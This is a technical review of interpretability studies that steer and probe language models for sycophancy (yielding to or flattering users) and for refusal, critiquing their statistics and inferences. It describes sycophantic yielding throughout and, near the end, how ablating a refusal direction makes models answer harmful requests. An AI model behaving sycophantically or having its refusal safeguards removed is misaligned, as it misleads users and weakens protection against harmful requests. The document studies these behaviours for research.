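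Without steering, $s$ averaged 1.01 in Gemma, which agreed with the user 59% of the time, and 3.00 in Qwen, which did so 84% of the time. Contested questions in philosophy have no answer key, so a high score means only that the model's choice matches the user's view. The model might have made the same choice if the prompt had left that view out.

They steered in both directions, at a middle layer and at every token position. They tried coefficients from 500 to 5,000 in Gemma and from 50 to 500 in Qwen, whose activations are smaller. They used half the questions to choose a coefficient for each vector, then measured the vector's effect at that fixed coefficient on the other half. Ten random vectors served as a control.

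### How large the reductions were

| Vector | Gemma: change in $s$ | Gemma: answers siding with the user (percentage points) | Qwen: change in $s$ | Qwen: answers siding with the user (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, subtracted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic, added | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's advocate, added | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge, added | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
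| Random, average of ten | −0.25 | −2.1 | −1.06 | −10.3 |

The three critical roles lowered $s$ by an average of 0.60 in Gemma and 1.93 in Qwen, which is 68% and 98% of the reduction from CAA. The effects were statistically significant in every test after correction for multiple comparisons.

The ranking of the two models depends on the measure. By count of answers rather than average $s$, the critical roles achieved 103% of CAA's reduction in Gemma (9.2 points against 8.9) and 62% in Qwen (13.0 against 20.9). Much of the difference between the measures comes from the judge vector, which in Qwen lowered $s$ considerably but changed fewer answers than the random vectors did.

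In Qwen, the random vectors produced more than half of CAA's effect. Qwen initially favors the user's option by odds of about 20 to 1, and almost any disturbance may bring those odds closer to even. If we subtract the random vectors' effect from both the critical roles' reduction and CAA's, the critical roles achieve 55% of CAA's reduction in Gemma and 96% in Qwen, although the effects may not be additive.

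Results for two other critical roles, scientist and contrarian, also suggest that steering in many different directions can change Qwen's score. Kelkar and colleagues left these roles out of the average because the coefficients chosen for them had opposite signs in the two models. In Qwen, steering *away* from the contrarian role lowered $s$ by 2.28, more than CAA did. They attribute this to how the role vectors happen to lie relative to each model's sycophancy axis. But if moving away from a contrarian makes Qwen disagree more, the doubt in the skeptic and devil's advocate roles probably doesn't explain their whole effect.

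### Agreeable roles

In Gemma, adding vectors for agreeable roles barely increased sycophancy. The peacekeeper vector changed $s$ by −0.05, pacifist by +0.10 and collaborator by +0.05. Kelkar and colleagues conclude that the effect is asymmetric, with critical roles reducing sycophancy more than agreeable roles increase it.

Kelkar and colleagues' Qwen results provide little evidence on this. The coefficients chosen for peacekeeper and collaborator were negative, so the reported figures are for steering away from those roles. Adding the pacifist vector at a coefficient of 500 made the model only repeat a phrase. Qwen also sided with the user so often that the rate could not increase much, as they acknowledge.

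In Gemma, the asymmetry depends on comparing the effects with zero. Random vectors lowered $s$ by 0.25. Relative to them, the agreeable roles were nearly 0.3 higher on average and the critical roles about 0.34 lower, which is close to symmetrical. This comparison is rough because the results table gives no coefficient for the random vectors, but it suggests that an agreeable role may push toward agreement while the disturbance from steering pushes away from it. The weak effect of the "agreeable assistant" prompt in Llama 2 is a reason not to expect a large increase in any case.

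### One mechanism or two

The cosines between the critical roles and the CAA vector were all small.

| Role | Cosine with CAA in Gemma | Cosine with CAA in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.06 | −0.10 |
| Devil's advocate | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| Judge | 0.09 | −0.04 |

The CAA vector points toward sycophancy, so a role vector that worked by including some of the reversed CAA vector would have a negative cosine with CAA. The cosine is negative in Qwen, but at a coefficient of 200 the skeptic vector moves the activation only 20 along the reversed CAA direction, a tenth as far as CAA steering does. If effects scale with distance, that movement would account for about 0.2 of the 1.82 reduction. In Gemma, the component along CAA should slightly increase sycophancy. Nearly all the effect of the role vectors must therefore come from the parts perpendicular to CAA.

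Kelkar and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is better understood as a property of the persona than as a single steerable direction. They are more cautious about the cosines, writing that being perpendicular to CAA "suggests, but does not establish, mechanistic independence". The caution is justified, because one mechanism could produce these cosines. In the earlier example, two vectors moved the same trait equally but had a cosine of only 0.36.

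Suppose the reversed CAA vector and a role vector, both of length 1, have the same component $s_g$ along a single direction $g$ that reduces agreement. If their remaining parts are perpendicular, their cosine is $s_g^2$, so components of 0.3 give a cosine of 0.09. The cosines in Qwen fit this explanation, with $s_g$ between 0.2 and 0.33. The cosines in Gemma are zero or have the wrong sign, so the remaining parts there would have to point in slightly opposite directions, which is possible. Without a baseline, cosines of 0.06 and 0.09 may not be meaningful.

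Kelkar and colleagues propose what they call a definitive test, which is to remove the CAA component from a role vector and steer with what remains. It would not settle the matter. In the example above, the remainder is $r - s_g^2 c$, and its component along $g$ is

$$s_g - s_g^3 = 0.3 - 0.027 = 0.273$$

The remainder would keep 91% of the effect even with only one mechanism. A more informative test would compare the changes that the two vectors cause in later layers, or block a component there and check whether both effects disappear.

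### Accuracy when the user is right

A vector that made the model disagree with everyone would score well on the philosophy questions. To check for this, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen 16 simple claims, some true (2 + 2 = 4) and some false (water is an element). Qwen handled 12 correctly without steering, 14 with the judge vector, 13 with skeptic, 12 with devil's advocate and 9 with CAA. In the conference version of the paper, they conclude that the critical roles preserve accuracy when the user is correct and that CAA does not.

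Sixteen questions are too few to support this conclusion, as the paper's appendix partly concedes by calling them suggestive. The totals mix true and false claims, so they don't show how often the model agreed with a user who was right. The grading is also doubtful. A model of Qwen's size surely knows more than three quarters of such facts, and all the answers under random steering were counted as wrong because they hedged. A different rule for hedged answers could change how the methods rank, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer role vectors to CAA.

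*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* measures sycophantic agreement separately from agreement with users who are right. As the steering strength rose from 0 to 2, sycophantic agreement fell steeply, while agreement with users who were right about hard facts stayed above 70%. The two kinds of agreement occupied largely distinct subspaces, with most of the angles between them from 65 to 89 degrees, but the steering direction lay about equally in both. This geometry would not have predicted the selective effect, which is another reason not to infer a mechanism from an angle.

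Whether a CAA vector represents sycophancy or agreement in general may also depend on the layer. According to *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), difference-of-means vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement begin to diverge around layer 10, have a cosine of about 0.07 by layer 25, and move closer together again from layer 30. Vectors for sycophantic praise are nearly perpendicular to both throughout, with cosines below 0.2. A vector that stops a model from adopting a user's philosophical views might therefore not reduce its praise for a bad poem. Kelkar and colleagues did not test praise.

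### Emotion directions from stories

A direction can change sycophancy even if its source contains neither an instructed role nor a sycophantic answer. In an experiment on Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, researchers generated 600 short stories for each of 21 emotions and attitudes and averaged the models' activations over each set. They then removed the main directions of variation among emotionally neutral stories on the same topics. The models read supplied stories that portrayed feelings rather than an assistant's answer to a user.

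Adding the average of the happy, loving and proud directions made both models more sycophantic, as judged by another model. Adding a people-pleasing direction, averaged from approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing stories, also raised the rate of sycophantic answers, from about 20% to 80% in Qwen and from about 17% to 62% in Gemma.

The people-pleasing direction overlapped heavily with positive emotion, so the researchers removed the shared component and steered with the remainder, the kind of test Kelkar and colleagues propose for role vectors. The remainder no longer increased sycophancy, whereas positive emotion still did after they subtracted people-pleasing from it. In Qwen, steering with the people-pleasing remainder reduced the sycophancy rate only to about 18%, hardly below where it started. It is therefore safer to say that the direction lost its effect without positive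 emotion than to say, as the researchers do, that the remainder lowered sycophancy.

The subtraction was informative because the two directions had so much in common. It shows that a vector's label can misdescribe the part of the vector that produces its effect, and the same may be true of a vector labeled "skeptic". It doesn't show that models use these emotion directions when they flatter someone without being instructed to.

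### Vectors for admitting a hint

For a behavior related to sycophancy, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, July 2026) compares a supplied-answer vector with one from the model's own uninstructed responses. Models were given multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor. The behavior was admitting the hint, which means mentioning it in the written reasoning. A model can follow a hint without admitting it, or admit it and answer differently.

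They built four vectors for each setting, and the names don't make the sources obvious.

| Name | How they built it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Difference of means between the model's own responses, which a judge model sorted by whether they mention the hint | Spontaneous contrast |
| Synthetic | Difference of means between template responses that mention the hint and ones that ignore it | Supplied-answer contrast |
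| Optimized, specific | Adjusted until the steered model readily produces a supplied response that mentions the hint | Supplied target, with no contrast |
| Optimized, generic | The same, with a supplied response that only resolves to consider any hints | Supplied target, with no contrast |

Steering worked reliably only in the largest model, Gemma 3 12B. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, all four vectors increased the share of responses that acknowledged the professor's hint by 24 to 28 percentage points.

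Nguyen and colleagues compared the directions on GPQA, a harder set of science questions. In Gemma 3 12B, the spontaneous and supplied-answer vectors had a cosine of 0.80. The model always gave its most probable response, so the two spontaneous groups contained different questions, while both supplied-answer groups used the same questions. This high cosine means that differences between questions can't make up most of the spontaneous vector. In the two smaller models, the cosines were 0.26 and −0.01, but steering had little effect in either, so it is unclear whether their vectors represented the behavior.

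The optimized vectors were nearly perpendicular to the other two in every model, with cosines no larger than 0.04. Nguyen and colleagues infer that similar behavior does not require a shared direction. Measuring the cosines on GPQA weakens this inference, because the large effects were on MMLU. On GPQA, the spontaneous vector increased admission of the professor's hint in Gemma 3 12B by only 6 points, with a margin of error of 9. As with the vectors of Venkatesh and Kurapath, similar effects are weak evidence that the vectors produce the same behavior if all the effects are small.

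Steering also left the models' use of the hints almost unchanged. On MMLU, Gemma 3 12B chose the professor's wrong answer 32% of the time before steering with the spontaneous vector and 35% after. The share of those answers that concealed the hint fell from 31% to 5%. The agreement between the two sources in this model therefore concerns disclosing an influence, and vectors for giving in to an influence might not agree as well.

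## Sycophancy: directions from the model's own yielding to users

Just before a model replies to a user who objects, researchers have found almost no usable direction for reading whether it will yield. After the reply, they have found nearly perfect ones, though by then the words of the reply often show whether it yielded. Most of the experiments below sort the model's own replies, with exceptions noted, and only one includes both orders and social pressure.

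### From pushback to a direction

To get a direction from yielding, researchers ask the model factual questions and keep those it answers correctly. A scripted user then objects to each answer, and the model answers again. A judge sorts the second answers by whether the model yielded or held firm, and the researchers subtract the firm group's average activation from the yielding group's average.

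*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, from September 2026, applies this procedure to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, with questions from the TriviaQA benchmark. The user objects by doubting the answer, claiming expertise, getting upset, or saying that everyone else disagrees. Qwen switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% of these exchanges, and Llama in 43.1%.

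A text search would put a reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" in the firm group because it contains the correct answer, Mars. The researchers instead used another language model to judge the replies, and found that a text search would have understated yielding by about 18 percentage points in Qwen and 24 in Llama. They excluded replies that dropped the first answer without committing to another, which made up 1.4% of Qwen's replies and 8.2% of Llama's.

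A spontaneous contrast usually compares different questions. Here the models always chose the most probable next token, but because the user objected in four ways, the same question could still produce both outcomes. The researchers used only the questions $Q$ that did, and averaged the differences within questions:

$$d = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(\bar a_q^{\,\text{yield}} - \bar a_q^{\,\text{firm}}\right)$$

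This removes the subject matter of the question but adds the wording of the objection. Llama yielded most often to the upset user (52.4%), so upset users are more common in its yielding group than in its firm group. Qwen yielded most often to plain doubt (49.7%).

### A null result before the reply

The researchers took activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its second answer. They measured reading by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen yielding example scores higher than a randomly chosen firm one:

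$$\text{AUC} = P\left(d \cdot a^{\text{yield}} > d \cdot a^{\text{firm}}\right)$$

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means that every yielding example scores above every firm one. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with equal spread, $\text{AUC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $d'$ is the discriminability index of Braun and colleagues. A $d'$ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76. Before the experiment, the researchers set the pass mark at an AUC of 0.70, which corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.74.

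A pilot with 26 yielding and 26 firm replies from Qwen gave an AUC of 0.81. But it scored the same replies that the direction came from, and every example helps to form the average against which it is scored. If the activations were pure noise spread evenly over $D$ dimensions, with $n$ examples in each group, the apparent separation would be about

$$d' \approx \sqrt{2D/n}$$

For Qwen's 1,536 dimensions and 26 examples per group, this is about 11, which would look like perfect separation. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the effective $D$ is much smaller. An effective $D$ of 17 would reproduce the pilot's AUC of 0.79 at the layer the researchers later selected. With the same $D$, the expected AUC for the full sample's unequal groups (143 yielding and 212 firm replies) is 0.62, which is what they found. Noise alone could therefore explain the whole in-sample result.

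The full study included three safeguards. The researchers scored each question with a direction made from the other questions. They repeated the analysis 20 times with the labels shuffled within each question, and set the threshold at the mean of those runs plus two standard deviations. As a positive control, they used the same method to look for a direction separating prompts with an objection from prompts without one.

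| AUC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Same replies that made the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Held-out questions, best layer | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Control: objection present or absent | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Neither model scored near 0.70. Qwen's score barely exceeds the threshold from shuffled labels, and choosing the best of 28 layers would raise the score a little even if there were no signal. A rough estimate from the published counts shows that ranking the replies only by type of objection, most effective first, gives an AUC of about 0.56 or 0.57 in both models without using their internals. The small signal in Qwen could therefore come from the wording of the objection.

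The positive control is a much easier task because the two kinds of prompt contain visibly different text. It shows that the method works but gives little evidence of how well it detects a weak signal. The shuffled runs give better evidence of this, and the researchers note that an AUC of 0.62 to 0.65 would have comfortably exceeded their thresholds.

The null result covers a single direction at one token position in two very small models. The researchers had planned to intervene on the direction only if it passed the reading test, so they did not test whether it affected the models' behavior.

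### Nearly perfect reading after the reply

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, a 2026 conference paper, also studied yielding to a user who objects, in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. The study trained logistic regression probes on different components of each model. In Gemma, the best probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate and the best on MLP outputs was 97.3% accurate. Among the probes on attention heads, the parallel units within each attention component, only those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were highly accurate.

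The models are somewhat larger than those in the null result, and the probes are of a different kind, but the position of the activations probably matters more. The researchers' two example conversations contain the same question, first answer and objection, and differ only in the reply. Before the reply, the activations in two such conversations would be identical. A probe that tells them apart must therefore use activations from the reply, where phrases such as "My apologies" already show whether the model yielded.

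The researchers don't say who wrote the replies they used to train the probes. A model that always picks the most probable token could have written only one of the two example replies, so at least some of the training replies may have been supplied to the model rather than written by it. The steering tests, however, used the models' own answers.

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B: correct answers abandoned | Llama 3.2 3B: correct answers abandoned |
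|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Probe directions in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction in MLP outputs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Random directions in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Random direction in MLP outputs | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |

In Llama, steering the attention heads halved the rate of yielding, while the other two probe directions did no better than random ones. The evidence from Gemma is weaker. Its percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, in which case the best result would be that Gemma abandoned 31 of 90 correct answers with steering, compared with 35 of 86 without it. Gemma's accuracy after the objection rose more clearly, from 42.6% to 53.6%, partly because steering helped it correct answers that were wrong at first.

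The effect of steering the heads also varied across other benchmarks. Yielding in Gemma fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of school science questions. In Llama, it fell from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU and from 53.4% to 46.7% on ARC. The truthfulness prompt reduced yielding slightly more than steering did for Llama on MMLU.

### Why a readable direction may not steer

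A direction can be readable because it records a decision the model has already made, even if it doesn't influence that decision. Suppose one coordinate of the activation determines whether the model yields and another only records that it has begun to. On both coordinates, the yielding and firm groups differ by 2 on average, but the standard deviation within each group is 2 on the causal coordinate and 0.2 on the recording one.

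The difference of means is $(2, 2)$, which gives both coordinates equal weight. A classifier such as linear discriminant analysis divides each coordinate's gap by that coordinate's variance, so its direction is proportional to $(2/4,\ 2/0.04) = (0.5,\ 50)$. Logistic regression behaves similarly when the groups are bell-shaped with equal spread.

| Direction, scaled to length 1 | Separation when reading ($d'$) | Movement of the causal coordinate per unit of steering |
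|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| Classifier | 10.0 | 0.01 |

The classifier is much better at detecting sycophancy but has little effect on its cause. If researchers take activations from a reply that already contains an apology, the classifier has plenty of clear evidence that the model yielded.

This example may explain why the residual-stream probe failed to steer, but the experiment doesn't show that the residual stream is the wrong place to steer yielding. A head adds its output to the residual stream through a fixed linear map, so pushing on a head has the same effect as adding a particular vector to the residual stream at that point. Either the probe's direction was poor for steering, or pushing on heads in several layers works better than pushing on one layer.

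Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of direction on three behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Logistic regression worked best for reading deception and awareness of high stakes, and the difference of means worked best for steering them, as in the example above, but the reverse was true for sycophancy. They attribute this partly to the data, which consisted of supplied replies. They also found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for reading, as one would expect if later layers contain a clearer record of a decision made earlier.

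### Factual and opinion sycophancy

A direction that both reads and steers sycophancy may still cover only one kind of yielding. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* separates giving way on a fact from adopting a user's opinion. GPT-5-mini wrote the user's first message, which contained a false claim or an opinion, and a first reply that corrected the claim or took a neutral position on the opinion. The user then objected with one of ten stock phrases, such as "That's plain wrong." Gemma-3-12B-IT or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the second reply, so any yielding was the model's own, although GPT-5-mini had written the position it gave up. GPT-5 then sorted the second replies.

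For each model and each kind of sycophancy, the researchers kept 500 conversations in which the model yielded and 500 in which it held firm, with equal average lengths. They read activations at the end of the model's second reply. They trained logistic regression probes on one kind of sycophancy and tested them on both. They also trained a classifier on only the words of the replies.

| AUC on the test set | Factual probe | Opinion probe | Words only, trained on the same kind |
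|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, factual | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Gemma, opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama, factual | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

In Gemma, the factual probe's AUC was 0.07 lower on opinions than on facts, and the opinion probe's AUC was 0.06 lower on facts than on opinions. In Llama, the drops were 0.30 and 0.22. The researchers conclude that Gemma represents the two kinds of sycophancy similarly and Llama represents them more separately. The cosine between the steering vectors was high in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama.

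These drops compare scores on two test sets that may differ in difficulty, so it is fairer to compare both probes on the same test set. In Gemma, the factual probe scores only 0.02 below the opinion probe on opinions, while the opinion probe scores 0.11 below the factual probe on facts. The contrast between the two models is large on either measure.

The results for Gemma are weaker evidence about its internal states, because a classifier given only the words did almost as well as the probe. Gemma often yields with a stock phrase such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", whether the dispute is about a river or a museum. A probe that recognized the phrase would transfer well between facts and opinions. The researchers tested the words-only classifier within each kind of dispute but not across the two. Training it on one and testing it on the other would show how much of the transfer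 comes from wording.

Treating factual and opinion sycophancy separately helped somewhat in Llama. A single vector made from both kinds reduced factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% at best before too many replies became unclassifiable. With a separate vector and multiplier for each kind, the lowest rates were 9% and 7%.

### Agreement, genuine agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Daniel Vennemeyer and colleagues divide the behavior differently, into agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with one who is right, and praising the user. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each behavior and could steer each one independently. The independent steering is stronger evidence that the directions are separate than the small cosine similarities between them.

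The transcripts used supplied replies rather than the model's own. In a typical example, a geography professor says they believe Bishkek is in Germany and asks which country the model thinks it is in. One transcript continues with a reply that agrees, and the other with a reply that names Kyrgyzstan. The results therefore concern how a model represents text that agrees with a user. A model may process its own decision to agree in the same way, but the data can't show whether it does.

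Bajwa and Poesio trained their sycophancy probes on the same data. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it agreed with a false claim and as candid if it stated the truth. To keep the probes from learning only to detect agreement, they made 29% of the candid group cases where the user was right and the reply agreed. But every sycophantic reply agrees with the user, so the two groups' rates of agreement differ by 71 percentage points, and a difference of means will include much of the difference between agreeing and not agreeing.

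The labels also confound sycophancy with falsehood. Every sycophantic reply in these data is false and every candid one is true, so a probe that detected only false statements would score perfectly. The test on a new subject, arithmetic, can't expose this problem because its data are built the same way. One remedy would be to add false replies that don't agree with the user, such as one placing Bishkek in Japan.

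### Personas crossed with social pressure

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) come closest to testing instructions and pressure in one design, in *Gotta Catch them all*. They put Gemma 2 9B in 948 written situations, combining eight settings, such as a workplace or a hospital, with eight kinds of pressure, including flattery, group conformity and moral appeals. They paired each situation with three sycophantic personas in the system prompt: one that agrees to preserve harmony, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. A fourth persona, balanced and honest, served as the baseline.

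For each persona, Jain and colleagues took the activation at the last token before the reply and subtracted the baseline activation for the same situation. This contrast comes from instructions and doesn't depend on what the model then wrote. Linear probes separated the three personas perfectly from layer 14 onward, the earliest layer examined. A language model that saw only the replies and chose among five personas, including an anti-sycophantic one, was right 57.8% of the time. Jain and colleagues infer that different internal modes produce similar behavior. But each persona is a fixed paragraph at the start of the prompt, so a probe could identify it from traces of that text in the activations.

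Directions for different personas were similar, with cosines between 0.63 and 0.87 at layer 18. Jain and colleagues interpret the shared part as a general sycophancy direction. That part could also include whatever distinguishes the three accommodating descriptions from the balanced one.

The type of pressure affected which part of the activation space changed most. Flattery mainly moved activations along directions specific to the approval-seeking persona, while group pressure moved them along those for harmony and conflict avoidance. Where a type of pressure brought out a persona only weakly, the activations often changed outside that persona's subspace. Jain and colleagues describe this pattern but don't give the sizes of the shifts. Their prompts contained both an instruction and pressure, so the results show that pressure alters the effect of an instruction, but not which subspace pressure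 would engage by itself.

Behavior varied less, because the personas raised sycophancy close to its maximum. A language-model judge scored sycophancy from 0 to 1, and the personas averaged between 0.79 and 0.99 for every kind of pressure, compared with about 0.35 for the baseline. Flattery and appeals to status had the strongest effect, and moral appeals had the weakest.

To test whether the subspaces influence behavior, Jain and colleagues added each persona's average shift, restricted to eight principal components, to baseline runs. This recovered 98% of the behavioral change for the approval-seeking persona, 86% for harmony and 40% for conflict avoidance. The last two figures are unreliable because results varied between situations with a standard deviation of about 230 percentage points. Removing up to 32 such components from the persona runs had less than 7% of the effect of erasing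 the whole layer. The components can therefore induce at least one persona's behavior but are not necessary for it.

Jain and colleagues then removed the personas. They wrote 80 new scenarios, 20 for each persona and 20 neutral ones, in which any pressure came from the situation alone. The harmony scenarios used an emotionally invested friend, the approval scenarios a chance of promotion, and the conflict avoidance scenarios an angry counterpart. A new probe separated the three kinds with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. At that layer, the directions from these scenarios had cosines of only 0.08 to 0.12 with the persona directions.

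This low agreement is the closest available comparison of directions from instructions with directions from pressure, but it does not compare instructed with spontaneous sycophancy. The new scenarios are labeled by the pressure applied, and nobody checked whether the model gave in. A probe could therefore tell them apart by detecting an angry person or a promotion. A direction built from replies in which the model yielded might agree with the persona direction more or less than the directions from these scenarios do.

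### Ranking and threshold

The persona probes also show that a probe can pick up useful information in a new setting and still classify little better than guessing. A probe trained on the personas was right 35.0% of the time at layer 18 and 45.0% at layer 22 when applied directly to the 60 scenarios with pressure but no persona. Guessing would give 33.3%. After Jain and colleagues standardized each feature separately within each setting, accuracy rose to 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22.

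They attribute the initial failure to an offset. A system prompt with a persona shifts every activation by roughly the same vector $\delta$, whichever persona it describes. In the simpler case of a yes-or-no probe that flags an example when $w \cdot a + b > 0$, the shift changes the score to

$$w \cdot (a + \delta) + b = (w \cdot a + b) + w \cdot \delta$$

Every score changes by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the threshold may now be in the wrong place. If firm and yielding replies score around −1 and 1, a shift of 3 moves them to 2 and 4. The probe still ranks them correctly, but with a threshold of 0 it flags them all as yielding.

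Bajwa and Poesio chose AUC as their main measure of reading partly because no fixed threshold is comparable between training data and new data. AUC is reasonable for comparing directions, but using a probe as an alarm also requires a threshold. A high AUC on a new kind of influence doesn't show that the old threshold will work there.

Standardizing is not always possible either. Jain and colleagues calculated the means and spreads from the whole set of new scenarios, which contained equal numbers of each kind. Anyone monitoring a single conversation has no such set. In a set with a different mix, the correction would remove part of the signal. The 81.7% accuracy is also the best of six layers and represents 49 of 60 scenarios. Accuracy at the other layers was between 45% and 65%.

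### Sycophancy or all agreement

A model steered to yield less might agree less with everyone. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* tests this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by having users take both sides of 25 topics. For example, one user says that cats are better than dogs, and another says the opposite. A model that agrees with both is following the user, but one that agrees only with the first may favor cats regardless of what the user says.

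The author, Matthew Buchan, sampled 20 of the model's own answers to each statement, sorted them into agreement and disagreement, and took the difference between the two groups' mean activations at layer 8 before the reply. On topics held out from training, these activations predicted agreement with an AUC of 0.81. This does not contradict the null result for yielding, because the split between agreement and disagreement includes cases where the model accepted true statements or rejected false ones. A direction that reflected only whether a claim was true could predict many of the answers.

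On seven topics, the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time, averaging 93%. Steering against agreement reduced that average by 89%. On established facts such as the shape of the Earth, agreement with users who were right started at 96% and fell by only 14% or 20%, depending on which of Buchan's calculations is used. The direction therefore suppresses agreement in general, though unevenly. In a smaller test with a random direction, the reductions in the two kinds of agreement differed by only 7 percentage points.

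Steering reduced agreement more on topics where the model had more often agreed with the less favored side. The correlation was 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. One explanation is that the model only weakly favors one answer over the other on these topics, so a small intervention changes its answer. If so, the experiment may measure how strongly the model favors an answer more than its tendency to please the user.

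Even this spontaneous contrast depended on an instruction. The prompt told the model to act as a friend in casual conversation and give its genuine opinion. It did not tell the model to agree, and it was the same in both groups, so its effect should largely cancel in the subtraction. But when Buchan removed the friend role, agreement on the seven topics fell from 93% to 5%. A vector that looks fairly selective under the prompt it came from can also be much less selective under another. Without the friend role, the same vector at half the usual steering strength reduced agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%, compared with a reduction of only 3% under the friend prompt.

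Steering against sycophancy may also make a model less responsive to new information from any source. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that yielding to a user's false claim is one case of how models generally revise their answers when new information appears in the conversation. In four frontier models, a false claim changed answers more often when it was attributed to a credible outside source than when it came from the user. Telling the models that the user would never see the answer made little difference, which is hard to explain if they yield mainly to win approval.

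Models that resisted users also tended to resist better evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a suggestion from a source described as reliable 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. On half of the test questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so some of this resistance left wrong answers uncorrected.

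Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off within models when they used steering and system prompts to reduce sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Reductions in deference to users correlated at 0.90 with reductions in deference to reliable sources. That figure combines both methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of steering. They also removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy, which left performance on standard benchmarks largely intact but made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. A direction that reduces yielding may therefore act on the model's general readiness to change its mind, and an evaluation that includes only mistaken users can't detect this.

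## Refusal: ordered by a system prompt or chosen by the model

The usual refusal direction comes from refusals that nobody ordered, but it mixes refusal with the harmfulness of the request. In one experiment, researchers ordered models to refuse on both sides of the contrast, so the results show how well the harmfulness signal persists under that order but don't measure the direction for ordered refusal. Indirect evidence about that direction comes from behavioral tests of system prompts and from comparisons between refusals given for different reasons.

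### Harmful against harmless requests

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) established the standard method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took harmful instructions from four safety benchmarks and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks for assistants. They ran 128 of each through 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and recorded activations at the formatting tokens between the user's instruction and the reply. They then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful average at each layer and each of these tokens to get candidate vectors. They kept the vector that best controlled refusal on another 32 instructions of each kind without otherwise changing the model much.

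This contrast is effectively spontaneous, since nobody told the models to refuse. The groups are sorted by request rather than by response, but the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and seldom refused the harmless ones, so sorting by response would have given almost the same groups.

Adding the vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing the direction made them less likely to refuse harmful ones. For example, Gemma 7B normally lists three benefits of yoga when asked, but with the vector added it refused, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

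The yoga reply illustrates the confound. Requests in the two groups differ in whether the model refuses them and also in whether they are harmful. If $R$ is the part of the activation that goes with refusing and $H$ the part that goes with a harmful request, then

$$\bar a_{\text{harmful}} - \bar a_{\text{harmless}} = H + R$$

The reply is compatible with two explanations. The vector may have caused the model to represent yoga as dangerous, which led it to refuse. Or the vector may have caused the model to begin a refusal, and the model then cited danger because that is the most common reason for refusals in its training.

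To tell $H$ from $R$, researchers need cases where harmfulness and refusal don't coincide, such as a harmful request that the model answers or a harmless one that it refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while activations at the formatting tokens that follow cluster by whether the model refuses. Leaving these formatting tokens out of the prompt reduced refusal of harmful instructions from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B. Arditi and colleagues took their activations from the formatting tokens, so their vector probably represents refusal more than harmfulness.

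Steering with the harmfulness direction also produced refusals, so a vector that causes refusal does not necessarily represent refusal. The harmfulness and refusal directions had opposite effects, however, in a task designed to tell them apart. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B they diverge most in the late layers. According to *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), recognizing harm and writing a refusal are separate stages, and post-training mainly strengthens the second. An instruction to refuse could in principle act on either stage.

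### An order to refuse everything

In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) choose a refusal direction without looking at what the model writes. They score each candidate vector on internal evidence, including how closely the activations for harmless requests resemble those for harmful ones once the vector is added. The hardest test they could think of was a model that refuses everything, since its replies don't show which requests it would ordinarily refuse.

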